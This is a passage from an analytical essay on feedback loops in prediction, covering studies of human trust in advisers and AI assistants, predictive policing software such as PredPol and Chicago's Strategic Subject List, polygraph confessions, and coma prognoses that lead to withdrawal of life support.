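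Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones even without feedback, as long as the advisers' judgements were independent of their own. They suggest that people use their own confidence to do this. Someone who is sure of an answer will conclude that an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, and will trust that adviser less in future.

Even a simple count of agreements contains some information. If a person is right with probability a and an independent adviser with probability b, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability

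ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A person who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time on 62 per cent of questions. With an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time, they will agree on 54 per cent. The better adviser agrees more often, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

Judging an adviser by how often they agree with a person fails when both make the same mistakes. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time, an adviser who just repeated their answers would always agree with them but also be right only 70 per cent of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung found predictable distortions in trust when judgements were correlated. Koehler and Beauregard's experiments suggest that this can happen when a person hears the advice before forming an opinion. A doctor who sees a risk score before examining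 the patient may later feel that the score agreed with their independent assessment.

### Learning from feedback about AI

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, tested whether people trust an AI more when they can see its results or when they get an explanation of how it works. Their 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date. They first made predictions alone, then saw the AI's predictions and could revise their own. Some also got an explanation of which facts influenced the AI's predictions, and some learned what each couple had decided.

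Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Someone who moved from 40 per cent to 60 per cent when the AI predicted 80 per cent scored 0.5, for moving half the distance. Feedback raised this measure more reliably than explanations did, but neither made people's predictions much more accurate. When people had followed the AI and then learned that their own first prediction had been better, they trusted the AI significantly less on later couples and often moved away from its advice.

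In a more recent study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. The table gives the share of students who ended up choosing the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

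| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

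The first two experiments ended with a question the student had been unsure about. The third ended with the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. In some groups it gave a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

With feedback, students followed an assistant with a good record more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no clear difference, and chance could explain the gap between 38 and 48 per cent. In the second experiment, students without feedback still rated the assistant that had always been right as making fewer mistakes than the others, but they didn't follow it more often in the final conversation.

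This seems to conflict with Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people can judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that the way they chose the questions may explain the difference. The first four were questions that the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly, so the students' own confidence was no help in judging the assistant. The assistant could also argue for its answers, unlike a recorded voice saying "left" or "right". In an older study that Jones and colleagues discuss, people had to date historical events, and an absurd guess, such as 1450 for the US Constitution, could reveal a bad adviser. A wrong answer to a question with only two options is less obvious.

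### Do hits raise trust, or only errors lower it?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people trusted the assistants from the beginning and lost trust when they saw errors, rather than gaining trust when they saw successes. In the first two experiments, students followed the always-correct assistant about as often without feedback (90 per cent) as with it (95 per cent). But when 90 per cent of people already follow the advice, seeing it succeed can't raise that figure much.

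The third experiment left more room for trust to grow. In it, 67 per cent of students who received feedback followed the assistant that had always been right, compared with 38 per cent of those who received none. Each group had roughly 50 students, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Feedback confirming four successes probably made students rely on the assistant more, but the reason is harder to determine because it also showed that two of the students' own confident answers were wrong. They may have lost confidence in themselves rather than gained trust in the assistant. Either change would make a decision-maker rely on a predictor more.

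The one-line hints are more like a risk score or a crime forecast, which usually comes without an argument. With a record of four correct hints, the share of students who followed the last one rose only from 19 to 25 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. So the best evidence that hits raise trust comes from conversations, and it may not apply equally to a tool that only prints a number.

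High initial trust is itself a risk, because people sometimes accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. This tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, doesn't require a record of success. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of students still followed an assistant they had seen get four questions wrong in a row. If trust starts high, hits produced by acting on predictions may matter mainly because they keep trust from falling. Reliance would then look steady rather than growing, and the predictor would keep a reputation it would have lost if people had seen its errors.

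### When people see errors

There is also good evidence that people trust algorithms too little, a reluctance psychologists call algorithm aversion. Ahn and colleagues cite a review by William Grove and Paul Meehl of 136 studies that compared algorithms with human judges on health-related predictions. The algorithms did better in 64 studies and about as well in another 64, and the humans did better in only eight. Grove and Meehl found that such algorithms were still not widely used. Ahn and colleagues also cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and other research in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

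However, people do not always prefer human advice, and some studies have found "algorithm appreciation", where people rely on algorithms too much. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded 83 per cent of participants and human advisers 65 per cent, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

If professionals ignore a predictor, a credibility loop can't start, because nobody's actions are making the predictions come true. If they use it but lose trust quickly after an error, a bad predictor should not last long. This is a serious objection to the idea that such loops are common, but it depends on people seeing the errors, which acting on a prediction can prevent.

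In the earlier intensive-care example, most of the model's false positives disappeared from the records because doctors acted on them. On a single ward, the remaining errors could be too rare for most doctors to notice. Suppose a test wrongly predicts death for ten patients a year who would survive with treatment, and doctors end treatment for nine of them. Only one patient will survive, so only one error will be visible. If several doctors work on the ward, most of them might see no errors all year.

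Professionals who override a predictor limit the harm it does and help to check its accuracy. A doctor who continues treatment despite a test's bad prognosis may find out that the prognosis was wrong, and can tell colleagues. A hospital that required doctors to follow the test would lose this information.

Algorithm aversion can also lead a hospital to drop a good model if nurses' visits prevent the returns it predicted, making its warnings look like false alarms. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid anything that went badly early on and so never learn that it would have gone better later. A ward that dropped a good model after several apparent false alarms might not keep the records that could show the model had been right.

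Participants in the experiments of Pescetelli and Yeung, Ahn and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues could not affect the outcomes, because the dots were already in the boxes, the couples had already decided, and the physics questions had fixed answers. The feedback was therefore a fair test of the adviser. If the students' choices had determined which answers counted as correct, the assistant that was always wrong could have built up the same record as the one that was always right. Students who overlooked their own influence would probably have followed it at a rate closer to 67 per cent than to 21 per cent.

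### Hits that people produce themselves

That last step is an inference, and the five-round experiment described earlier counts against it, because participants did not give the AI credit for hits that their own behaviour had produced. They may have realized that they had caused the hits, trusted the AI so much at the start that their trust could hardly grow, or not noticed the improvement. If people recognize hits that they produced themselves, credibility loops should be rare, but if their trust was already high, the hits could still have helped to maintain it.

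An experiment could separate the explanations by giving two groups the same record of hits from a predictor that guesses at random. People in the first group would act on the predictions and cause the hits. Each person in the second group would watch a record produced by someone in the first, without knowing what caused the hits. If people allow for their own influence, the first group should trust the predictor less than the second. If both groups trust it equally, and more than at the start, then people in the first group are crediting the predictor with hits their own actions caused.

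## Policing: patrols, risk lists and lie detectors

Real police departments have bought forecasts much like those in the example of the three captains. The best-known supplier was PredPol, a Californian company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its method came from models of earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks nearby. Burglaries show a similar pattern, since a break-in raises the risk of another one close by for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres wide and give the expected rate of crime in square n at time t as

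λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the square's long-term rate, and the sum covers earlier recorded crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each earlier crime temporarily raises the rate, with θ determining how many further crimes it leads to on average and ω how quickly the effect fades. Every day the software updated its estimates from the past year's records and listed the 20 squares with the highest rates, which officers were to patrol when they had time to spare.

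The formula uses no information about who lives in a square or where the police have been. The lack of patrol data matters more for some crimes than others. Police usually record a burglary because the victim calls them. A drug sale has no victim who will call, so police usually record it only if an officer sees it. Suppose residents of a district report five burglaries a month and no drug sales, and each patrol finds ten drug sales and no burglaries. Doubling the patrols would double recorded drug crime and leave recorded burglary unchanged.

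PredPol used this distinction to defend its product in Mic's article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Victims' reports also have gaps, since many victims never call the police and some groups call more often than others, but an extra patrol does not automatically widen those gaps.

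### Two models of patrols and records

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use an urn to model the problem. The urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime records, and each draw represents a forecast based on them.

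If both areas have the same amount of crime, the police never find this out. The share of visits to each area settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the visits.

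This can take a very long time. If the two areas start with equal records, the first area's record would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the second got 90 per cent of the visits. Over any realistic period, luck and the starting records would matter more than the one-point difference in crime. Software that drops old records, as PredPol's did, would reach that share much sooner, because each new record has more influence.

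Victims' reports make a large difference, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the final split when the records combine both kinds of crime. For the same two areas, the formula gives these results.

| Weight on victims' reports | Visits to the area with slightly more crime |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
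| 100% | 52.4% |

The correct share is 52.4 per cent, or 11 parts in 21. With equal weight on both kinds of record, the error is too small to notice, but it grows when the areas differ more. At rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the second area would get 73 per cent of visits instead of 67. Ensign and colleagues assume that victims in both areas report crime at its true rate, but acknowledge that real reporting is noisier and more uneven.

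They also propose correcting the data by discarding more of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. Suppose officers spend 90 days in one area and ten in another, and find a crime on a tenth of the days in each. They will record nine crimes in the first area and one in the second. Keeping 10 per cent of the first area's records and 90 per cent of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 crimes in each, which removes the false difference.

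Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, in 2010 with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use seemed fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed extra policing at Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

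That result shows bias in the starting data rather than a feedback loop. To study a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm would have sent police, and fed these extra crimes back into it. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for targeted and other areas grew over the year. Lum and Isaac chose the 20 per cent figure themselves. The Markup (2021), a news organization, also points out that the study did not use any forecasts that police had received.

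Critics also objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were also a version of the police department's crime reports. However, they were reports of drug crimes, most of which officers discover themselves. The simulation is therefore good evidence about what would happen if police used such software for drug crime, but much weaker evidence about burglary.

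Both models describe outcome feedback loops, not credibility loops, because the police follow the forecasts just as closely on the last day as on the first. For a credibility loop, officials would also have to cite the extra recorded crime as a reason to rely on the software more. Lum and Isaac suspected something similar, though their simulation did not test it. They wrote that software lends "unwarranted legitimacy" to biased policing, and Isaac said in an interview reprinted by the AI Incident Database that police basically use it "to validate police decisions".

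### Did patrols make the forecasts come true?

Trials that Mohler and colleagues ran with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, provide some evidence. In Los Angeles, an algorithm and a human analyst each chose 20 map squares per shift, and a random draw decided whose squares the officers got that day. The officers did not know the squares came from two sources. On days when they got the analyst's squares, they did not use the algorithm's forecasts, so the researchers could measure something close to how accurate those forecasts are when nobody acts on them.

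In the city's Southwest Division, 46 of 986 crimes (4.7 per cent) fell inside the algorithm's squares when officers did not have its map, and 38 of 981 (3.9 per cent) did when they had it. If patrols had made the forecasts come true, the share should have risen. The fall is small enough to be chance, but the figures show no sign of a large self-fulfilling effect. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Victims' reports should keep such an effect small for these crimes, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened with drug crime.

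Mohler and colleagues think the patrols deterred crime, which would make the forecasts partly self-defeating. They estimate that patrols based on the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 per cent. They got this figure by comparing days when officers spent more time in the squares with days when they spent less. But officers went there only when they were free, and they would have had less free time on days with a lot of crime, so crime may have reduced patrols as well as patrols reducing crime. In Foothill Division, where each method had 62 days, police recorded 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's.

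*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) looked at arrests in the same trials. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts'. A department that judged forecasts by arrests would have concluded that the algorithm was twice as good. But the algorithm's squares also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two.

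Officers patrolled both sets of squares, so the comparison can't show how many arrests the patrols themselves produced. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they also had a stake in the results. Even so, they warn in their paper that "pessimism may be warranted" if such software uses data on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion over.

### A hit rate below 1 per cent

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the software but hardly used it, which made the town a good place to test it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts from 2018, leaving out the 129 that coincided with a police visit. Fewer than 100, or under half a per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A companion article, *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), reports 32 matches among 5,722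 forecasts of robbery or serious assault, a rate of 0.6 per cent. The rate for burglary was 0.1 per cent.

The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That seems too harsh for robbery and assault, given how low the base rate was. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 squares of the size The Markup used. It had 139 reported robberies and serious assaults in 297 days, and each forecast lasted a little over 11 hours. A random square would have matched one of these crimes about 0.05 per cent of the time, so 5,722 random forecasts would have had about three matches, compared with the software's 32. For burglary, the software's hit rate was only two or three times the rate expected by chance.

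The Los Angeles figures look better partly because they use a different measure, the share of crimes that fell inside the squares. The Southwest Division had 46 crimes in about 4,700 unused squares, or roughly one per hundred, which is close to Plainfield's result for robbery and assault.

The software therefore had some skill in Plainfield, but that did not make it useful. Officers would have had to visit about 180 squares for each forecast of robbery or assault that matched a crime. Crime clusters on a few blocks in most cities, so an officer who knew the town would also have done better than random guessing. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. The company told her department that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

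Plainfield and Elgin both stopped using the software. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police mentioned concerns about accuracy, but said that officers had rarely used it, "if at all". The department had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Journalists produced the hit rate five years later. In these two departments, officers' doubts seem to have kept a credibility loop from starting.

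The Markup asked 38 departments when their officers had visited the predicted squares, but only Plainfield supplied more than one or two days of data, so most of the others could not be checked in the same way. Without such records, when a predicted crime doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or a patrol prevented the crime. The Markup also found that, in 11 departments, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day. This is further evidence against a strong self-fulfilling effect, unless officers there were also ignoring the forecasts.

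### Hits as advertising

While Plainfield's police were losing interest in Geolitica, the company's website was advertising with a quote from one of their sergeants, Larry Brown. He described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted location and wrote "I love our successes." Guarino told The Markup that he did not know of the incident. With 80 forecasts a day, some would land near a robbery by luck, and customers who read about one hit would not learn about the thousands of misses. Geolitica used the hit to gain credibility, but nothing suggests that a patrol had produced it.

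An official endorsement can also overstate the evidence. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, reports that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did and that the difference was statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more. A police chief who relied on the government's summary would have more confidence in the software than its own developers could justify.

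Chicago's Strategic Subject List comes closer to a credibility loop. It named people at high risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or shooter. In a 2013 pilot, the police gave local commanders the names of 426 people to help them prevent violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared these people with similar people who were not listed. Being listed made no difference to their chance of being shot, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, as with selective checking in medicine, people on the list would have seemed more dangerous than equally dangerous people who were not on it, even if every arrest was correct.

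By 2016, supporters of the list were citing arrest figures. *Chicago Police* (2016), an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, reported that the list included more than 70 per cent of the people shot that year and more than 80 per cent of those arrested in connection with shootings. The arrest figure is poor evidence if detectives were using the list to choose suspects. The victim figure avoids this problem, since consulting a list can't add to the number of people shot. But how much it shows depends on the length of the list. A version the city released in 2017 had scores for nearly 400,000 people, and a list that long can include most victims without identifying who is in particular danger.

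The police relied on the list at least as much after the evaluation. They told Chicago magazine that the evaluation had tested an early version and that Version 5 was more than three times as accurate. They also said, in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, that the list was now part of how the department held its managers to account. ABC7 Chicago reported a "renewed emphasis" on the list and quoted Alderman Ariel Reboyras, who said "It does work" because taking one person off the street probably prevents a lot of crime.

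Chicago therefore had all the parts of a credibility loop. Officers probably used the list to find suspects, people on it were arrested more often, supporters cited arrests as a sign that it was accurate, and the department used it more. But we lack evidence that the arrests caused the department to rely on it more. A rise in murders could also explain the change, since it put the police under pressure to act. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos argued in Bryan's *CPD’s ‘Heat List’ Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that nobody could tell what was working until the police revealed how people got onto the list and what officers did with it. The department later abandoned the list, according to Just Tech's *CPD Decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’*.

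### Confessions and the polygraph

The polygraph, or lie detector, is a much older case. It records a suspect's breathing, sweating and blood pressure, and an examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other questions. If the suspect seems to be lying, the examiner usually presses for a confession. The psychologist William Iacono has argued that this routine can make even a worthless test look almost perfect.

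Suppose police investigate 200 crimes. Each has two suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The police pick one at random to test first, and test the other only if the first one passes. The polygraph is no better than a coin toss, so half of those tested fail. Examiners question everyone who fails, and 40 per cent of the guilty suspects confess, while none of the innocent ones do.

The police will give 300 tests and get 30 confessions, all from people who failed. In ten of these cases, the innocent suspect had already taken the test and passed, so the confession shows that the pass was correct too. A researcher who accepts only cases settled by a confession will therefore find 40 correct results and no errors.

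| | Tests | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Tests that a confession settled | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The errors stay hidden because guilty suspects who pass are not asked the questions that might have made them confess, and innocent suspects who fail have no easy way to prove the test wrong. Once a suspect fails, the police may also stop looking for anyone else. If a few of the innocent suspects who failed gave false confessions, the researcher would count their results as correct too.

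In a study published in 1991, Christopher Patrick and Iacono searched Canadian police files for evidence other than confessions, then had examiners rescore the original polygraph charts without knowing the outcome. The examiners were right about only a little over half of the suspects whom the other evidence had cleared. The files contained hardly any such evidence about guilty suspects, so the study provides much better evidence about errors with innocent people.

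The polygraph is probably better than chance. In its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the US National Research Council found a median AUC of 0.86 across laboratory studies, where researchers know who is lying, and 0.89 across field studies. The Council concluded that tests about a specific incident could detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection", but warned that the studies probably overestimated accuracy in real use. Laboratory studies avoid the problem with confessions, but a volunteer who lies about a staged theft has much less to fear than a real suspect.

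The report also considered screening, where liars are rare. Its example has 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, set to catch eight of the spies, would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Only 0.5 per cent of the people who failed would be spies, about the same as the hit rate of the Plainfield forecasts. An agency that counted only confessions would not see most of these errors.

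Iacono thinks examiners trust the test partly because they regularly get confessions and seldom learn of their errors. A reputation for accuracy may also reinforce itself, because suspects who think the machine can't be fooled have more reason to confess after failing, and their confessions improve the reputation. A detective may therefore be right to value the polygraph for producing confessions even if it is inaccurate, but would be wrong to treat a failed test as strong evidence against a suspect who keeps denying the crime.

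### Current practice and rules

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. A larger company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's patrol software, but told The Markup that it had not bought the code for predicting crime. SoundThinking promoted the combined product as a way to make good use of limited staff, which is a different claim from being able to predict where crimes will happen. Geolitica had already begun to change its pitch. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. San Ramon bought the cheapest, and only the most expensive included automatic daily guidance on where to patrol.

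Maps of where officers have been can help a department manage its patrols. Departments also need such records to test a forecast properly, but the records alone don't show whether the forecast was right. The United States has no national ban on predictive policing, but some cities have acted on their own, including Santa Cruz, California, which banned it in 2020.

Kent Police, which took part in the trials with Mohler and colleagues, ended its contract with PredPol in 2018. A superintendent said the software had a good record of predicting where crimes would happen, but that it was harder to show that the police had used its predictions to reduce crime. British interest in predictive policing has continued. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that nearly three quarters of the country's police forces had used a predictive system, mostly to make predictions about places rather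 than people. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for the first stage of an AI crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict from profiling or personality traits alone whether someone will commit a crime. A good hit rate would not make such a system legal. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts, and it generally does not cover forecasts about places.

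The Act also has rules, with later deadlines, for systems it classes as high-risk, which include several other police tools. If such a system keeps learning while in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which the Act calls "feedback loops". This rule targets outcome loops like the one in Ensign and colleagues' urn. It would not apply to a list that never learns from new data, even if each arrest the list led to made police trust it more.

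## Medicine: prognoses that decide treatment

Doctors in intensive care regularly face the choice in the coma example. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an invented patient, Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect that if he ever woke up, his quality of life would be extremely poor. After talking to his family, they withdraw life support, and he dies.

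Mertens and colleagues think this decision can be highly reasonable. But it leaves no way to find out if the prognosis was wrong, which matters because withdrawal is common. After cardiac arrest, withdrawal of treatment is the main cause of death among comatose patients who survive the first 24 hours. *Burying our mistakes* (2020) reports that as many as 70 per cent of deaths after acute brain injury of any kind follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. Such decisions are strongly correlated with a doctor's belief that the patient has little chance of surviving.

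### How doctors predict a poor outcome

After a cardiac arrest, doctors look for signs of severe brain damage. They check whether the pupils react to light and whether the patient blinks when something touches the eye. They record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), on which a nearly flat trace is a bad sign. They stimulate a nerve in the arm and see whether the signal reaches the surface of the brain. They may also scan the brain and measure neuron-specific enolase, a protein that injured nerve cells release into the blood.

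In this field, a positive result predicts a poor outcome, such as death or a vegetative state. A false positive is such a prediction for a patient who would have recovered with continued treatment.

After a negative result, doctors keep treating the patient, so they find out the result was wrong if the patient never wakes up. A positive result can lead them to withdraw life support, and then they can't find out whether it was wrong. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* covers 69 patients from whom one intensive care unit withdrew life support because of a poor prognosis. Sixty-eight died in the hospital, and the unit transferred the other. Many of the 68 might have died or stayed unconscious anyway, but nobody can tell which ones, so Mertens and colleagues argue that even the correct prognoses provide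 no evidence that the tests work.

Errors can also pass from old tests to new ones. Researchers judge a new test by comparing its results with what happened to the patients, which depends partly on the older tests doctors used. Suppose 100 of 200 coma patients would recover with continued treatment. An established test gives a bad result for 8 of those 100 and for 60 of the other 100. (Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7 per cent for the nerve test.) Doctors withdraw life support from all 68, and they die.

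Suppose researchers evaluate a new test that is always right. It predicts recovery for the 8 patients, but the records show that they died, so the researchers count 8 errors. A test that wrongly predicted death for those 8 patients and was right about everyone else would appear to make no errors.

Hiding the new test's results from the doctors would stop them from acting on that test as well, but it would not solve this problem, because the old test led to the deaths. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported taking even this precaution.

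The direct way to check a poor prognosis is to continue treatment and see what happens. However, if the prognosis is right, the patient may survive in the state that the family and doctors wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues conclude that doctors' duty to the patient often favours withdrawing treatment, even though doctors then can't find out whether the prognosis was right. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect ways to estimate how many patients would have recovered with continued treatment.

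### Estimates of who might have recovered

One method is to ask experts. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,431 patients who had died at a centre in Pittsburgh. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have held back some treatments. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

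| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 64 per cent figure may represent few lost recoveries, because a 1 per cent chance is small. If each of those 913 patients had exactly that chance, about nine would have recovered. Over the same period, 620 patients at the centre woke up and left hospital. The true number of lost recoveries could be well above nine, since some estimates were higher, but the experts' median estimate for all cases was below 1 per cent.

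Elmer and colleagues tested the experts by mixing in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The experts usually gave these patients a better than even chance. They could therefore recognize patients who would do well, but this doesn't show whether they could tell a patient with no chance from one with a 5 per cent chance. Without relying on such judgements, researchers can say only that between 26 and 86 per cent of all the patients in the study could have had a good outcome, depending on whether none or all of the 1,431 would have recovered.

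The experts had also gained their experience in a field where withdrawal is common. Elmer and colleagues describe what amounts to a credibility feedback loop, in which doctors learn to make prognoses from experience and each death after withdrawal seems to confirm the poor prognosis. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than experts from elsewhere. A credibility loop could produce this difference, but the outsiders may simply have been less certain about an unfamiliar hospital. The study did not measure whether doctors became more confident after such deaths.

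Another method is to compare patients who died after life support was withdrawn with similar patients whose treatment continued. Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, did this for traumatic brain injury, using data from TRACK-TBI, a research project at 18 US trauma centres. Sanders used demographic and clinical facts to estimate each patient's probability of having life support withdrawn, then matched patients who had it withdrawn with patients who had a similar probability but continued treatment.

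Of 90 patients who had died after withdrawal, 80 had a match. Six-month outcomes were known for 56 of these matches, of whom 31 (55 per cent) had died. More than 30 per cent of the survivors, or about one in seven of the 56, had regained at least partial independence. Among patients with the highest probability of withdrawal, nobody had recovered this far after six months, but two were living independently, with some limitations, after a year.

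The Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) reported on the study and described a loop in which withdrawing life support leads to more poor outcomes, which lead to more decisions to withdraw it. Sanders's results support the first step, since some of the patients who died might have recovered. They don't show that the deaths led to further withdrawals.

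Six months may also be too soon to judge. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a hospital group's account of its own matched study, reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent on others three months after their injury had regained at least partial independence within two years. The lead researcher, Shawn Eagle, said that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, whereas doctors often withdraw life support within three days. But the patients in this group had already survived for three months, so the results can't be applied directly to everyone who dies after an early withdrawal.

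Matching also works only if the patients are alike in everything that affects recovery. If doctors withdrew life support because of something they saw at the bedside but didn't record, the matched patients who stayed on life support would have had better chances from the start.

But many decisions depend on more than the patient's chances. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, reviewed 81 studies and found that age, race, insurance, religion, doctors' attitudes and hospital policies all influenced decisions to withdraw treatment. In US studies, doctors withdrew life support from white patients more often than from Black or Hispanic patients. Such differences make matching easier, because two patients with the same injury can receive different treatment for reasons unrelated to how well they would recover.

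The same differences make hospital records less reliable for building a prognostic model. Abboud and colleagues found that age predicts withdrawal of treatment regardless of how severe the injury is. If doctors withdraw treatment sooner from older patients, a model based on the resulting deaths will exaggerate how much age reduces the chance of recovery.

### Patients who stayed on life support

The most direct evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, and 68 had died or had serious disabilities.

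In the first week, doctors tested the pupil and blink reflexes of 83 patients. Of the 24 who had no reflexes, 5 went on to have a good outcome. The absence of reflexes therefore predicted a poor outcome correctly in 79 per cent of cases, compared with a 65 per cent rate of poor outcomes among all the patients tested. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all 24, those five patients would have died, and the prediction would have been correct in 100 per cent of cases.

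The test was more reliable later. Among patients whose latest test within two weeks showed no reflexes, only 1 of 17 had a good outcome. Combining tests also helped: no patient with two or more bad signs within two weeks had a good outcome. This is encouraging, but the study was small. Even if all 33 patients who recovered had taken at least two tests, the underlying false positive rate could still be up to about 9 per cent, despite no errors being observed.

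Goetze and colleagues had to leave out 39 patients from whom doctors had withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who had poor outcomes, which suggests that most of them would not have recovered. This conclusion relies on the same tests, but they had proved informative in patients whose treatment continued. The doctors also knew the results, so they might have treated some patients less intensively without withdrawing life support.

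The same problem affects research in places where law or culture discourages withdrawing life support. Elmer and colleagues cite several such studies, including Italian research concluding that electrical tests and brain scans can accurately predict a poor outcome within 24 hours. They warn that doctors in these places may still withhold treatments they expect to fail. A poor prognosis could then help cause the outcome it predicts, even if nobody switches off a ventilator.

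*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a Berlin hospital that combined several tests and usually waited at least a week before deciding. Its doctors continued life support for some patients who had a poor prognosis and were still unconscious when they left intensive care. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries among them. Doerrfuss and colleagues concluded that the hospital's method was unlikely to produce self-fulfilling prognoses.

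This is good evidence that careful prognoses are usually right, but it doesn't apply to any single test. In the same study, 18 patients had a nearly flat EEG while off sedatives, and one of them, a 67-year-old woman, had a favourable outcome.

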